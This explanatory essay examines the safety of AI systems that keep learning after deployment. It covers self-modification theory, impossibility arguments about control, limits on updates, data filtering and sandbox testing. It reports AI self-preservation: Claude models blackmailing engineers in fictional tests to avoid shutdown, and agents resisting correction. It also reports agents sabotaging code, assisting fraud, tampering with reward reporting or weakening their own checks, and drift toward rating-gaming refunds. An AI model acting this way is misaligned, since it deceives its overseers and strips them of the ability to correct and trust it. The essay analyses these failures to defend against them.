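An agent will rewrite its goal if it judges the future by the goal it will have then. An agent that overlooks how a rewrite would change its later actions is indifferent to the rewrite, and may damage itself by accident. Only an agent that foresees the change and judges it by its present goal has a reason to refuse. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that an agent won't modify itself if it requires a strict gain in value to do so. Everitt and colleagues later showed that, for agents of the third kind, any modification will be essentially harmless even when the agent breaks ties at random.

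Current language models don't meet these conditions. Nobody gives them an explicit utility function that covers all their behaviour, and their tendencies vary with the prompt. They also don't choose most of the changes they undergo. For example, OpenAI's training on thumbs-up ratings made GPT-4o more flattering without GPT-4o choosing the change. Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary reinforcement learning as self-modification in their model, even though it changes the agent's behaviour, so their theorem doesn't cover this kind of drift.

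A model may not foresee the effects even of changes it chooses. Irregular's coding agent, for instance, retrained its own underlying model to fix an application, and that kind of retraining could make a model comply with a request it used to refuse. Small changes can also alter the standard the system uses to judge later changes. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a test may miss such drift even if it records every update, because the criterion for accepting updates may have changed too.

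A system that drifts with every user's feedback is unsafe. Future systems may come closer to the theory and protect their goals, but this would help only if they had the right goals when they began to protect them. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent with a badly specified goal would resist when its designers tried to correct it. If designers intended it to learn better values over time, it might modify itself to stop learning them. Even an agent that kept its original goal could cheat by tampering with the program that reports whether it has won.

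### How continued learning could help

Learning during use also gives developers new ways to keep a system's values from drifting. For example, they can read its notes, where a line saying that refunds bring high ratings would be a clear warning. But reading the notes only catches lessons that look bad on their own. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, every lesson came from a harmless task, so a reviewer who checked them individually might have approved them all. To catch the problem, developers would have to test the agent with all its lessons in place.

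An agent with a good memory could also explain its past decisions more fully, provided it was honest about them.

Developers could also correct mistakes sooner. When a system misbehaves in a situation nobody had tested, they could train it on that case without waiting for the next release. Training on 200 good examples reversed emergent misalignment, which suggests that such corrections can be easy. However, when Shao and colleagues gave safety training to a model that had trained itself, its safety score rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before the self-training.

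Ideally, a system's original values would carry over to situations that its developers had not foreseen. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to achieve this at Anthropic by teaching models the reasons for correct behaviour along with the behaviour itself. Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training models directly on similar scenarios improved their scores on that test, but not on separate audits. The researchers then trained models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. Although the AI did not face the dilemmas itself in these examples, the models' misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, and they also did better on a separate audit.

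According to Claw Times, training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test. Training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, combined with stories about AI systems behaving well, also cut misbehaviour to less than a third.

But training on documents doesn't always work. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as compatible with good values. The researchers hoped the model could then learn to cheat without becoming misaligned in other ways, much as training on insecure code did no harm when the data presented the code as educational. They gave the model coding problems with faulty tests that it could pass by cheating, and the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. This result doesn't directly contradict that of Kutasov and colleagues,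 who taught reasons to behave well, because these documents taught the model to excuse cheating.

Serious failures continued after the work in May. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents.

If a system keeps learning, its good values also have to survive further training. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which started out better aligned stayed better aligned than the others through a later round of reinforcement learning. But that round used tasks meant to encourage harmlessness. A deployed system would learn mostly from ordinary jobs, where the feedback rewards it for finishing the work.

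## What theory proves about the limits of control

If ordinary work can teach a system to drop its safeguards, developers need a way to check and correct it as it grows. Some researchers use theorems about computation, logic and statistics to argue that this is impossible in principle. The theorems are mostly sound, but they usually concern perfect or fully general control, and people often draw much wider conclusions from them.

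### A harm test for every program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program, with a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can answer this for every program. Suppose there were such a procedure, H. A programmer could then write a contrary program that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text. The contrary program then does the opposite, running forever if H predicts "stops" and stopping if H predicts "runs forever". When the contrary program is given its own text, H's prediction about it must therefore be wrong.

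Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm can examine any program and its input, and always report correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program P that only calculates and so can't hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program does harm exactly when P halts.
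5. Harm's report on the new program therefore reveals whether P halts. This works for every P, so Harm would solve the halting problem. No such procedure can exist.

For example, P might check the odd numbers one by one and stop when it finds one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. P is only a few lines long, but to classify the new program correctly, Harm would have to determine whether any such number exists.

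Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program. Predicting whether it will do harm would then require predicting what every program does, so they conclude that nobody can compute a complete solution to containment. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* presented the result to the public.

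The theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong, so a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" is still possible. A cautious checker could approve a program only if it has a proof that the program is harmless, and reject everything else. It would reject many safe programs, perhaps including the number search, but it would never approve a harmful one, provided somebody had defined harm correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods exist, and say that the best case is a small but positive error rate. With a cautious checker, all the errors can be rejections of safe programs.

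### Programs that people choose to build

The best-known reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers care about the particular programs they build. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

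One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples now supports this reply. A "busy beaver" is a program that does the most before stopping, among very simple programs of a given size. No general method can identify them all, and in 2021 the five-state case was still open, with about 40 programs that nobody had proved would run forever. Researchers settled it in 2024. But Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation's Limits* suggests it may be the last case they ever solve, so even tiny programs can be extremely hard to analyse if nobody designed them to be easy to analyse.

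CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs, because engineers could build it not to. This is harder for a coding agent, which is useful because it runs whatever code a job needs. Even there, a time limit removes the halting problem, since a program that the system cuts off after an hour always stops. A comment on *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* notes that the programming languages Idris and Coq guarantee that any program that passes their checks will halt.

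In 1953, Henry Rice extended Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that people might not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. Fox (2024) disagrees in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, which develops a separate mathematical account of machines' traits, such as being intelligent, contained or moral. Fox found that Rice's theorem can't in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine has such a trait, so deciding this is not necessarily impossible.

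In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can verify every possible AI system, and argue that developers should therefore build systems they can verify. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each input, so it always halts, and so does any finite stack of such networks. If developers start with parts that provably have some property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it, they can build an unlimited number of systems with that property.

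Checking a network by trying every input is possible in principle but infeasible for a language model. If each token takes 17 bits, there are 2^17,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the outputs. A "judge" program tests each output and replaces any that fails with one that passes. Every output that leaves the system then passes the test, whatever the model's weights, so the method would suit a system that keeps learning. Melo and colleagues regard writing a judge that recognises harm as the main practical difficulty. They also point out that deciding whether a system is aligned doesn't make it aligned.

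An agent may never halt even if its model always does, because the agent keeps calling the model until the job is done. A fixed limit on the number of steps guarantees that the agent halts. Continued learning raises the same problem across sessions. Each session may end on time, but its notes or changed weights can affect the next, so limiting each session doesn't limit the series. A developer would also have to limit the series, for instance by requiring a fresh review after 1,000 sessions. A judge that sees one output at a time could miss harm that builds up over many of them.

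Complex systems can still be hard to predict. CSER acknowledges that they may have unintended consequences even when no theorem rules out predicting them.

### Yampolskiy's case against full control

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues more broadly that people can't be guaranteed both safety and control. It focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and distinguishes four kinds of control. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, it brakes at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would be good for them.

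Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox. A machine that is ordered to disobey breaks the order whether it obeys or not. But this shows only that no machine can carry out every order, because some orders contradict themselves. If a car says it can't follow such an order but still brakes when the passenger tells it to, the passenger hasn't lost any control over the car.

The other kinds of control conflict more seriously. A car that never overrides its passenger will follow dangerous orders from someone drunk or malicious, but letting it override those orders takes some decisions away from the passenger. Yampolskiy concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both". He accepts that people could trade some capability for more control, and that the resulting system might be very beneficial and carry limited risk. But he rejects this as a full solution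 because he considers partial safety inadequate when humanity's survival is at stake.

Whether advanced AI can be controlled therefore depends largely on the standard of control. In a paper on AI containment, Haider similarly defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. Engineers don't have complete control over aircraft either, but they can make crashes rare. Yampolskiy could fairly answer that an airline survives a crash and learns from it, while a superintelligence might cause a disaster that nobody survives. That is a good reason to demand a much lower risk, but it doesn't prove that a low enough risk is impossible.

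Yampolskiy also quotes opponents. Baumann argues that designers can choose an AI system's goals and structure, and need only one approach that works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, points out that an impossibility claim covers every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy replies, correctly, that nobody has proved the problem solvable.

Finally, the paper draws on control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems. In control theory, a system is controllable if a control signal can move it into any of its possible states. Some systems aren't controllable in this sense, but most engineers need much less control than that.

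### Controlling only what grows

Suppose two of a coding assistant's tendencies have drifted from the version its developer tested. Let x be the drift in how often it skips tests, and y the drift in how formally it writes. Skipping tests saves time, which encourages more skipping, so x grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step. The change in style fades by itself, so y shrinks by a factor of 0.9. The developer can apply a correction, u, that affects only x:

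new x = 1.1 × x + u

new y = 0.9 × y

If the developer measures x and sets u to −0.3 × x, then x shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each step. Now suppose the correction can reach only y. Both drifts start at 1:

| Correction | x after 20 steps | y after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 0.12 |
| −0.3 × x, acting on x | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Any correction that acts only on y | 6.7 | Depends on the correction |

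When the correction acts on x, the developer can't steer the assistant's writing style at all. The system therefore isn't controllable in Yampolskiy's sense, but engineers call it stabilisable because both drifts disappear. When the correction acts only on y, the developer can adjust the style as precisely as they like, but test-skipping grows without limit. The developer needs to be able to measure and influence whatever grows by itself, but doesn't need to influence everything.

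The correction above is also a partial answer to an argument by Yampolskiy. He cites a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that a regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates, and infers that people can't regulate a mind too complex for them to model. The theorem is about the best possible regulator, but the correction only has to be good enough, and it uses one measurement and one number.

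Self-modification makes control much harder because it can change the equations. The correction of −0.3 × x works as long as the growth factor stays below 1.3. If the assistant changes itself so that the growth factor is 1.25, the corrected drift still shrinks, by a factor of 0.95 per step. If the growth factor rises to 1.4, the corrected drift grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. A change could also make the assistant less responsive to correction. With the original growth factor and a correction one-fifth as strong, x would grow by a factor of 1.04 per step. Self-modification could also create a third drift that grows and that nobody measures.

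A developer can handle some of this by building in a margin, measuring the growth factor repeatedly, and strengthening the correction when it rises. This works only if the developer can measure the equations faster than they change. Real AI systems are harder to handle than the example because nobody can write down their equations or be sure which of their tendencies will grow.

### Machinery that maintains itself

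The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who has explained Landry's reasoning to AI safety researchers, argue that some of what grows will always be beyond correction. Ellen's post *The Control Problem* credits the technical argument to Landry. They call the theory substrate needs convergence, and *Substrate Needs Convergence* applies it to AI systems comprehensive enough to form self-sufficient machine ecosystems. Such machinery would have to make its own chips and repair its own factories without people.

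The parts of such a system affect their surroundings in countless ways. Some of these effects happen to help the parts last longer or multiply, so those parts become more common without any person or machine planning it. Machines need different conditions from living things (making chips, for example, requires extreme temperatures), so over a long time this selection would push the Earth towards conditions that suit machines and that people can't survive. A built-in control system would have to simulate, detect and correct these effects, and Landry and Ellen hold that it would miss most of them. They conclude that the only safe course is not to build such machinery.

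A commenter on Ellen's post asked why this outcome was logically necessary when the machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen replied that the argument is mostly about effects that no one chooses, while the commenter was picturing robots deciding where to build. Others have objected that people often resist dangerous incentives. Ellen answers that almost every part of the machine population would have to show restraint, because any parts that didn't would keep expanding.

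These replies explain how control might fail, but they don't prove that it must. Effects that escape correction need not grow without limit. Suppose one variety of machine multiplies 2% faster each year than the rest. If checks remove 5% of that variety a year, its share changes by a factor of 1.02 × 0.95, or 0.969, each year, and it dies out. If they remove only 1%, it grows about 17,000-fold relative to the rest over a thousand years. As in the example of the two drifts, correction can be imperfect as long as it is faster than growth. Designers could also reduce the variation that selection acts on by comparing each new copy of the software with the original.

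However, selection favours the varieties that the checks miss. A check that removes 5% of faulty machines on average may remove none of the variety that matters most. Machinery that learns has to change, so designers can't prevent all variation. Landry and Ellen have identified a real danger for systems that run unattended for a very long time. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped edit, leaves open whether the argument is correct. For now, AI depends on people to run the mines, factories and power stations it needs, and the argument is a good reason to keep it dependent.

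### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

An agent that builds a new version of itself has its own control problem. If it judges the future by its present goals, it will want the new version to share those goals, but it has to establish that the new version does. *Tiling Agents* describes an agent that creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which creates another, and so on. Researchers call this "tiling" because the pattern repeats.

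Suppose that, like a Gödel machine, the agent relies on proof. Agent 1 acts only if it can prove in a formal system, T, that the action is safe. It wants to build Agent 2, which is faster but follows the same rule and uses the same system. It can't foresee everything Agent 2 will do, so it needs a general argument:

1. Agent 2 will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
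3. Therefore everything Agent 2 does will be safe.

The second step also needs a proof in T, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. For any statement S:

if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S

If T could prove that all its proofs are reliable, it could prove that "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. The same theorem implies that a consistent system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. Agent 1 therefore can't approve Agent 2 on the grounds that whatever Agent 2 proves is true, even though both agents reason in exactly the same way.

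A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable, so Agent 1 could give Agent 2 a slightly weaker system, and Agent 2 could do the same for Agent 3. But if Agent 1 starts with ten levels, the series ends after ten agents, and each agent can prove less than the one before. Agent 1 could instead check each of Agent 2's proofs before Agent 2 acts, but that would lose much of the advantage of building a faster agent.

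The theorem shows only that Agent 1 can't be certain in this way that Agent 2 is safe, not that Agent 2 is dangerous. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic positive results for agents that maximize expected utility. But small doubts add up over many generations. If each new version has an independent 99.9% chance of being trustworthy, the chance that a thousand in a row are trustworthy is only 37%. To raise this to 99%, the risk at each step would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

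Developers might also avoid the problem by not letting the agent change the part of itself that judges changes. A comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about tiling research, proposes studying systems with a "fixed meta level", in which the learning procedure stays the same while what it produces becomes very powerful. System M, the unchanging controller that Dupoux and colleagues propose, would be an example. Such a system can't improve itself in some ways, but it never has to prove that a new version of the judging part is as good as the old one.

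### When a learner outgrows its evidence

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines another way self-modification can go wrong. A system might change itself so much that its data can no longer show whether it has learned anything.

The result depends on capacity (technically, VC dimension), which is the largest number of examples that a family of rules can fit whatever the right answers are. Suppose a program answers yes or no according to whether a curve lies above or below zero. If the curve is a polynomial of degree 9, it has ten adjustable numbers, so it can fit any pattern of answers at ten different points. It could match the results of ten coin tosses without helping us predict the eleventh.

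Now let the program raise the degree by one whenever this improves its score on the examples it has. Each change looks like progress, but if the changes never stop, capacity grows without limit. The usual guarantee in learning theory is that enough data will bring a learner close to the best rule available to it, whatever the source of the data. Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee still holds if and only if there is a limit on the combined capacity of everything the agent could turn itself into. Limiting each version separately isn't enough. A version that contains a single fixed rule has a capacity of zero, but an agent that could become any such version could fit any data.

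If we ignore constants and logarithms, the possible gap between the learner's error and the best achievable error is about

√(capacity / number of examples)

With a capacity of 10 and 1,000 examples, the gap is about 0.1. If the capacity rises to 250 and the data stay the same, the gap is 0.5, which is useless for a yes-or-no question.

Wang and colleagues propose a safeguard with two gates. One requires the new version to stay within a family of rules whose capacity the designer limited in advance, according to the amount of data. The other requires a clear improvement on separate test data:

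new test error ≤ old test error − (2ε + τ)

Here ε is the most that a test result is likely to differ from the true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, the test error has to fall by at least 5 points for the system to accept a change. Even if the test understated the new version's error by 2 points and overstated the old version's by 2, the true error would still have fallen by at least 1 point. Because every change lowers the true error by at least that much, a system that starts at 20% can change at most 15 times if no rule in the family can do better than 5%.

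The theorem assumes that examples are independent and come from one unchanging source, but a system that keeps learning after deployment faces a changing world and affects what it sees next. The theorem also concerns the worst case. Large neural networks often work well with far more capacity than this kind of theory would justify, so an agent that exceeds the limit loses a guarantee but won't necessarily fail. Measuring the capacity of a real agent, which may change its tools, memory and code together, is an unsolved practical problem.

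The two gates protect a system's ability to learn, but they don't necessarily protect people. If the test measured skill at breaking into computers, an agent could pass both gates while getting steadily better at it. The guarantee also fails if the agent can weaken the gates, and an agent optimizing for a higher score may have an incentive to do so. Wang and colleagues say that the gates must be unchangeable, enforced from outside, or protected by a further gate that checks changes to them. The last option creates a regress, because the further gate would also need protection. They don't claim to have solved this problem, but a developer can avoid it by keeping the gates where the system can't alter them.

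## Limiting and testing what a deployed system learns

Besides putting a gate where the system can't alter it, developers must also decide what the gate should check. It could check how much the system differs from the version its developer tested, what the system now knows, or how the system behaves in tests. Developers can already check all three to some extent, but most of their methods come from work on models that don't change after release.

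### Limits on how far a system can change

A bounded update has to keep the weights within a set distance of the tested version. If the limit is 0.2 and an update would take the weights to a distance of 0.5, the developer can shrink the whole change to two-fifths of its size. The developer has to measure the distance from the tested version, not the previous night's version, because small changes can add up. A system that moves 0.01 in the same direction every night is 3.65 away after a year.

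However, a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour, so it may be better to limit the change in the model's answers. A common measure is the KL divergence. If the tested version gives a certain kind of answer with probability p and the current version gives it with probability q, the divergence is

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

An average of this measure can hide a large change in a rare but important behaviour. Suppose a developer compares the two versions on 1,000 prompts, one of which asks for help with a weapon. If the chance of a refusal on that prompt falls from 99% to 1% and nothing else changes, the divergence on that prompt is 4.5, but the average over the 1,000 prompts is only 0.0045. If the assistant instead becomes more likely to open each reply with a greeting, from 50% to 60%, the average is 0.020. A limit of 0.01 on the average would therefore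 block the greeting and allow the help with the weapon. The developer needs separate, tighter limits for the behaviours that matter most, and has to know in advance which those are.

Lessons in plain text are easier to limit, because a developer can read and delete them. A filter can check what the system chose to keep as well as what users showed it. These checks don't catch everything. In the experiments on ordinary work, lessons that each looked harmless on their own made agents less safe. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent whose learning is all in files could start new agents with the same files without stealing any weights.

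A developer can also require approval before an update. The blog post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a system that learns from an output only after a monitor has accepted it, and predicts that this would reduce the system's ability only slightly. If a coding assistant deletes a project's backups to free up space and the monitor rejects the action, the assistant doesn't learn from it, even if the user was pleased with the result. This protects the system from learning mistakes that the monitor detects, but not from changing slowly through outputs that are each acceptable.

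When a bad update gets through, the developer can return to a tested version. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest automatic cut-offs that pause learning or roll it back when monitors can no longer predict how the system will develop. If the developer finds a fault on night 60 that was introduced on night 20, restoring the copy from night 19 loses 41 nights of learning. With a log of the training material, the developer can repeat the training from those nights without the examples that caused the fault, provided somebody can identify them.

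Storage can be a problem if every customer has a separate model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. Saving it every night for a year takes about 5 terabytes, or about 51,000 terabytes for 10,000 customers. If the system instead stores what it learns from each customer in a 100-megabyte adapter, the total falls to 365 terabytes. A developer can't roll back weights that anybody can download, because it can't recall the copies.

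Finally, a developer can leave the learner free to change and put a fixed controller over its actions, a method called shielding in reinforcement learning. A warehouse robot might learn its own routes while a separate program, which never learns, blocks any move that would bring it within two metres of a person. Nothing the robot learns about routes can weaken the rule. But the designer must be able to describe the robot's situation, its possible moves and the danger in exact terms, and Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that such methods don't transfer cleanly to general-purpose models. A fixed controller can stop a coding assistant from writing outside the project's folder, but it can't enforce a rule against misleading the programmer, because nobody can write down exactly which sentences would be misleading.

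It would help to keep safeguards in a part of the network that learning can't change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) lists separating stable parts from changeable ones as a possible requirement for such systems, but says that none of the requirements it lists is fully developed.

It is uncertain how much these limits reduce a system's abilities. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that bounded, readable updates may be enough for most office work, while the hardest research might need unbounded changes to the weights. Companies might then keep the unbounded system internal and release tested snapshots of it. They would have less reason to be this cautious if someone publicly released an unbounded system that was much more capable.

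### Limits on what a system knows

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a system instead of limiting how the system changes. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by filtering training data to remove biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of key terms. The strict filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage, which cut removals there from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

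The filtered models knew much less of the target material. They did no better than chance on questions without listed answer choices, and their general abilities did not decline. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtering remained effective, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

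O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 steps as many, because the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing power. The dataset they used, a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge, and its tests cost over $200,000 to create.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge after training. One such method, circuit breaking, trains small adapters to leave the network's activity unchanged on harmless text and scramble it on harmful text. It worked about as well as filtering until somebody trained the model further. Further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but had no effect on the filtered models, probably because training after the main stage tends to suppress an ability without removing it.

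Filtering has the opposite weakness. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage, while models with circuit breaking mostly could not. Combining the two methods protected better than either alone, but no model withstood an attack that used both further training and a helpful passage.

A developer might also confine dangerous knowledge to removable weights. In a technique called gradient routing, documents on a chosen topic update only a reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes before release or keeps for approved users. The method works to the extent that the remaining weights haven't learned the same things from other documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement with a similar effect, in which the model lacks the sensitive knowledge and only trusted users can connect it to a database that contains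 it.

All these methods suit a frozen model better than one that keeps learning. A researcher can attack a model by deliberately combining further training with helpful passages, but a system that updates its weights and reads its users' documents gets both in ordinary use. An assistant in a pharmaceutical laboratory would have to read much of the biology filtered out of its training data to do its job.

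Pooling makes this faster. If 10,000 assistants each read 100,000 tokens a day, and one token in 1,000 concerns the filtered topic, a shared model receives a million relevant tokens a day. After 300 days it would have received as many as the filtered models did in the experiment. The model might learn less from ordinary documents than from a dataset researchers chose for the purpose, but the developer would no longer have evidence that the filter worked.

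The developer could also filter what the system learns after release. This is harder than filtering a dataset, according to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, because a malicious user can supply harmful material one piece at a time, and each piece may look harmless. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model can at least inspect the whole dataset before training.

Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a precise fact comes from a few documents, which a filter can remove, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts. A filter may therefore keep a system from learning how to make a pathogen, but it won't stop the system from becoming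 more likely to help someone who asks.

### Safety methods that assume a static model

Limits leave gaps, so developers also have to test how the system has changed. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk from 2025 and 2026, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan argues that much of current safety practice assumes a model that doesn't change. A model card, for example, reports how a model did on fixed benchmarks and in attacks by testers before release. These tests are too expensive to repeat every time the model learns something. Chan says that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward, is also too large and costly a part of training to redo after every update.

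The last point is too strong for a single shared model such as Composer, which Cursor retrains every few hours. It is more convincing for Chan's hypothetical cases, in which every Fortune 500 company has a model that updates every minute, or half the world's adults have an assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

Some monitoring methods might still work on a system that keeps learning after release. A classifier can check inputs and outputs while people use the system, and a probe, which reads the network's internal activity, can do a similar job with much less computation. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate such monitors on the released version. As the system learns, a monitor may flag requests that the system now handles well, or miss new kinds of failure.

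Chan also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether a system treats two related cases alike. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night. The test doesn't require a list of correct answers, so it still works after the laws change. But a car that ignored red lights at all hours would pass it. Chan expects none of these methods to be sufficient alone.

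Researchers could also examine the mechanism behind a safeguard instead of testing the behaviour. If they knew which internal features produce refusals, they could check that those features were still there after every update, and might detect a loss before the system's answers changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this approach promising, but researchers don't yet have mature methods for tracking such features as a system learns.

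A system that learns from everything may learn from repeated tests and get better at passing them without getting safer. A developer can avoid this by testing a copy and then deleting it, but a faulty update can still pass by chance if slightly different versions of it are tested repeatedly. Suppose tests catch a fault 90% of the time, and a training program keeps submitting new versions of the faulty update until one passes. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The developer should therefore count and investigate failed attempts instead of just trying again.

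### Testing where learning leads

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing whole histories of learning to find out how further experience could change a system. Before release, evaluators would put many copies of the system in a controlled environment and let them learn over many sessions. Some copies would receive a fixed series of inputs, including deliberate attempts to corrupt them. Others would work with simulated users who react to what the system does, and some would choose their own next task. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning, measure each copy's abilities and tendencies, and then let it resume learning.

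Evaluators of a coding assistant could, for example, simulate one team that rewards speed, another that keeps asking for security exploits, and a third that gives contradictory instructions. They could then measure how often the assistant starts deleting files without asking first, and after which kinds of experience.

A sandbox needs to test many histories to catch rare failures. If one history in 1,000 ends with a broken safeguard, a sandbox with 100 histories has only a 10% chance of showing one, while 3,000 histories would give a 95% chance. Even if none of the 3,000 fails, the true failure rate could be just under one in 1,000, which would mean hundreds of failures among a million users. These estimates also assume that the simulated histories resemble real ones. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses doubt that developers can convincingly imitate months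 of memories in which each event led to the next.

The histories would also serve as training data for a monitor that forecasts a system's later abilities and tendencies from its current state and likely next inputs. After release, the monitor could warn a developer that a particular copy was likely to become dangerous, in time to intervene. Its forecasts would need to be calibrated, but it would not need to explain how the system works internally.

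Pacchiardi and colleagues admit that two features of complex systems could defeat the plan. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. If two copies start out differing by one part in a million of the whole scale and the difference doubles with every session, it spans the whole scale after 20 sessions. Better measurement helps very little, since forecasting ten sessions further ahead requires measurements about 1,000 times as precise.

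The other is that a system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and tends to stay in. The simulated customer-service agent that learned to give refunds shows how this might happen, because each refund could bring another high rating. Even if every history tested in a sandbox ends well, the tests may have missed the unusual experiences that lead to a bad pattern, and an attacker would look for those experiences. In both cases, testing can prove that the problem exists by finding a single example, but it can't rule the problem out, however many histories end well.

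Nobody yet knows how common these problems are in AI systems that learn, so Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to start by measuring them in current products with memory. They also recommend designing systems that are easier to predict. One option is a contractive update rule, which makes the differences between copies shrink with every session, as the corrected drift did in the example of the two tendencies. But the same rule shrinks useful differences too. What a copy learned many sessions ago would have almost no effect on it now, unless a new session taught it again. A developer would probably want contraction for tendencies such as honesty, and much less of it for knowledge of a customer's business.

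### An example with nightly updates

Some simple arithmetic shows how good the tests would have to be. Suppose a system updates every night, one update in 1,000 breaks a safeguard, and tests catch 90% of these. The chance of an undetected break on any night is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Over a year it is

1 − 0.9999^365 = 0.0358

or about 3.6%. A company might accept that risk for one system. But if 10,000 customers each have a copy that learns separately, about 358 of the copies would have an undetected break within the year. Better tests reduce the number in proportion:

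| Share of breaks that tests catch | Chance of an undetected break in one system in a year | Expected number among 10,000 separate copies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6% | 358 |
| 99% | 0.36% | 36 |
| 99.9% | 0.036% | 4 |

If all the customers shared one model, the expected number affected would still be 358, but there would be a 96.4% chance that nobody was affected and a 3.6% chance that everybody was. With separate copies, some failures are almost certain, but each affects only one customer. A shared model would be easier to test and repair, as the GPT-4o case showed.

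The figure of 358 assumes that a break the tests miss once stays hidden. If the tests miss breaks at random, the next night's tests would catch 90% of those that got through, and on a typical day only about one copy in 10,000 would be running with a broken safeguard. But if the tests miss a break because they contain no question about that safeguard, repeating them every night won't find it. Adding new kinds of test may therefore catch more breaks than running the old ones more often.

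The tests can also reject sound updates. If they reject 1% of them, 10,000 copies would produce about 100 false alarms a night, along with nine real ones. People would have to investigate all 109 to find the nine, or discard every rejected update and accept that the systems learn more slowly. Updating weekly would reduce the work, but each update would contain a week's experience and might be more likely to break something.

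### Medical devices and changes fixed in advance

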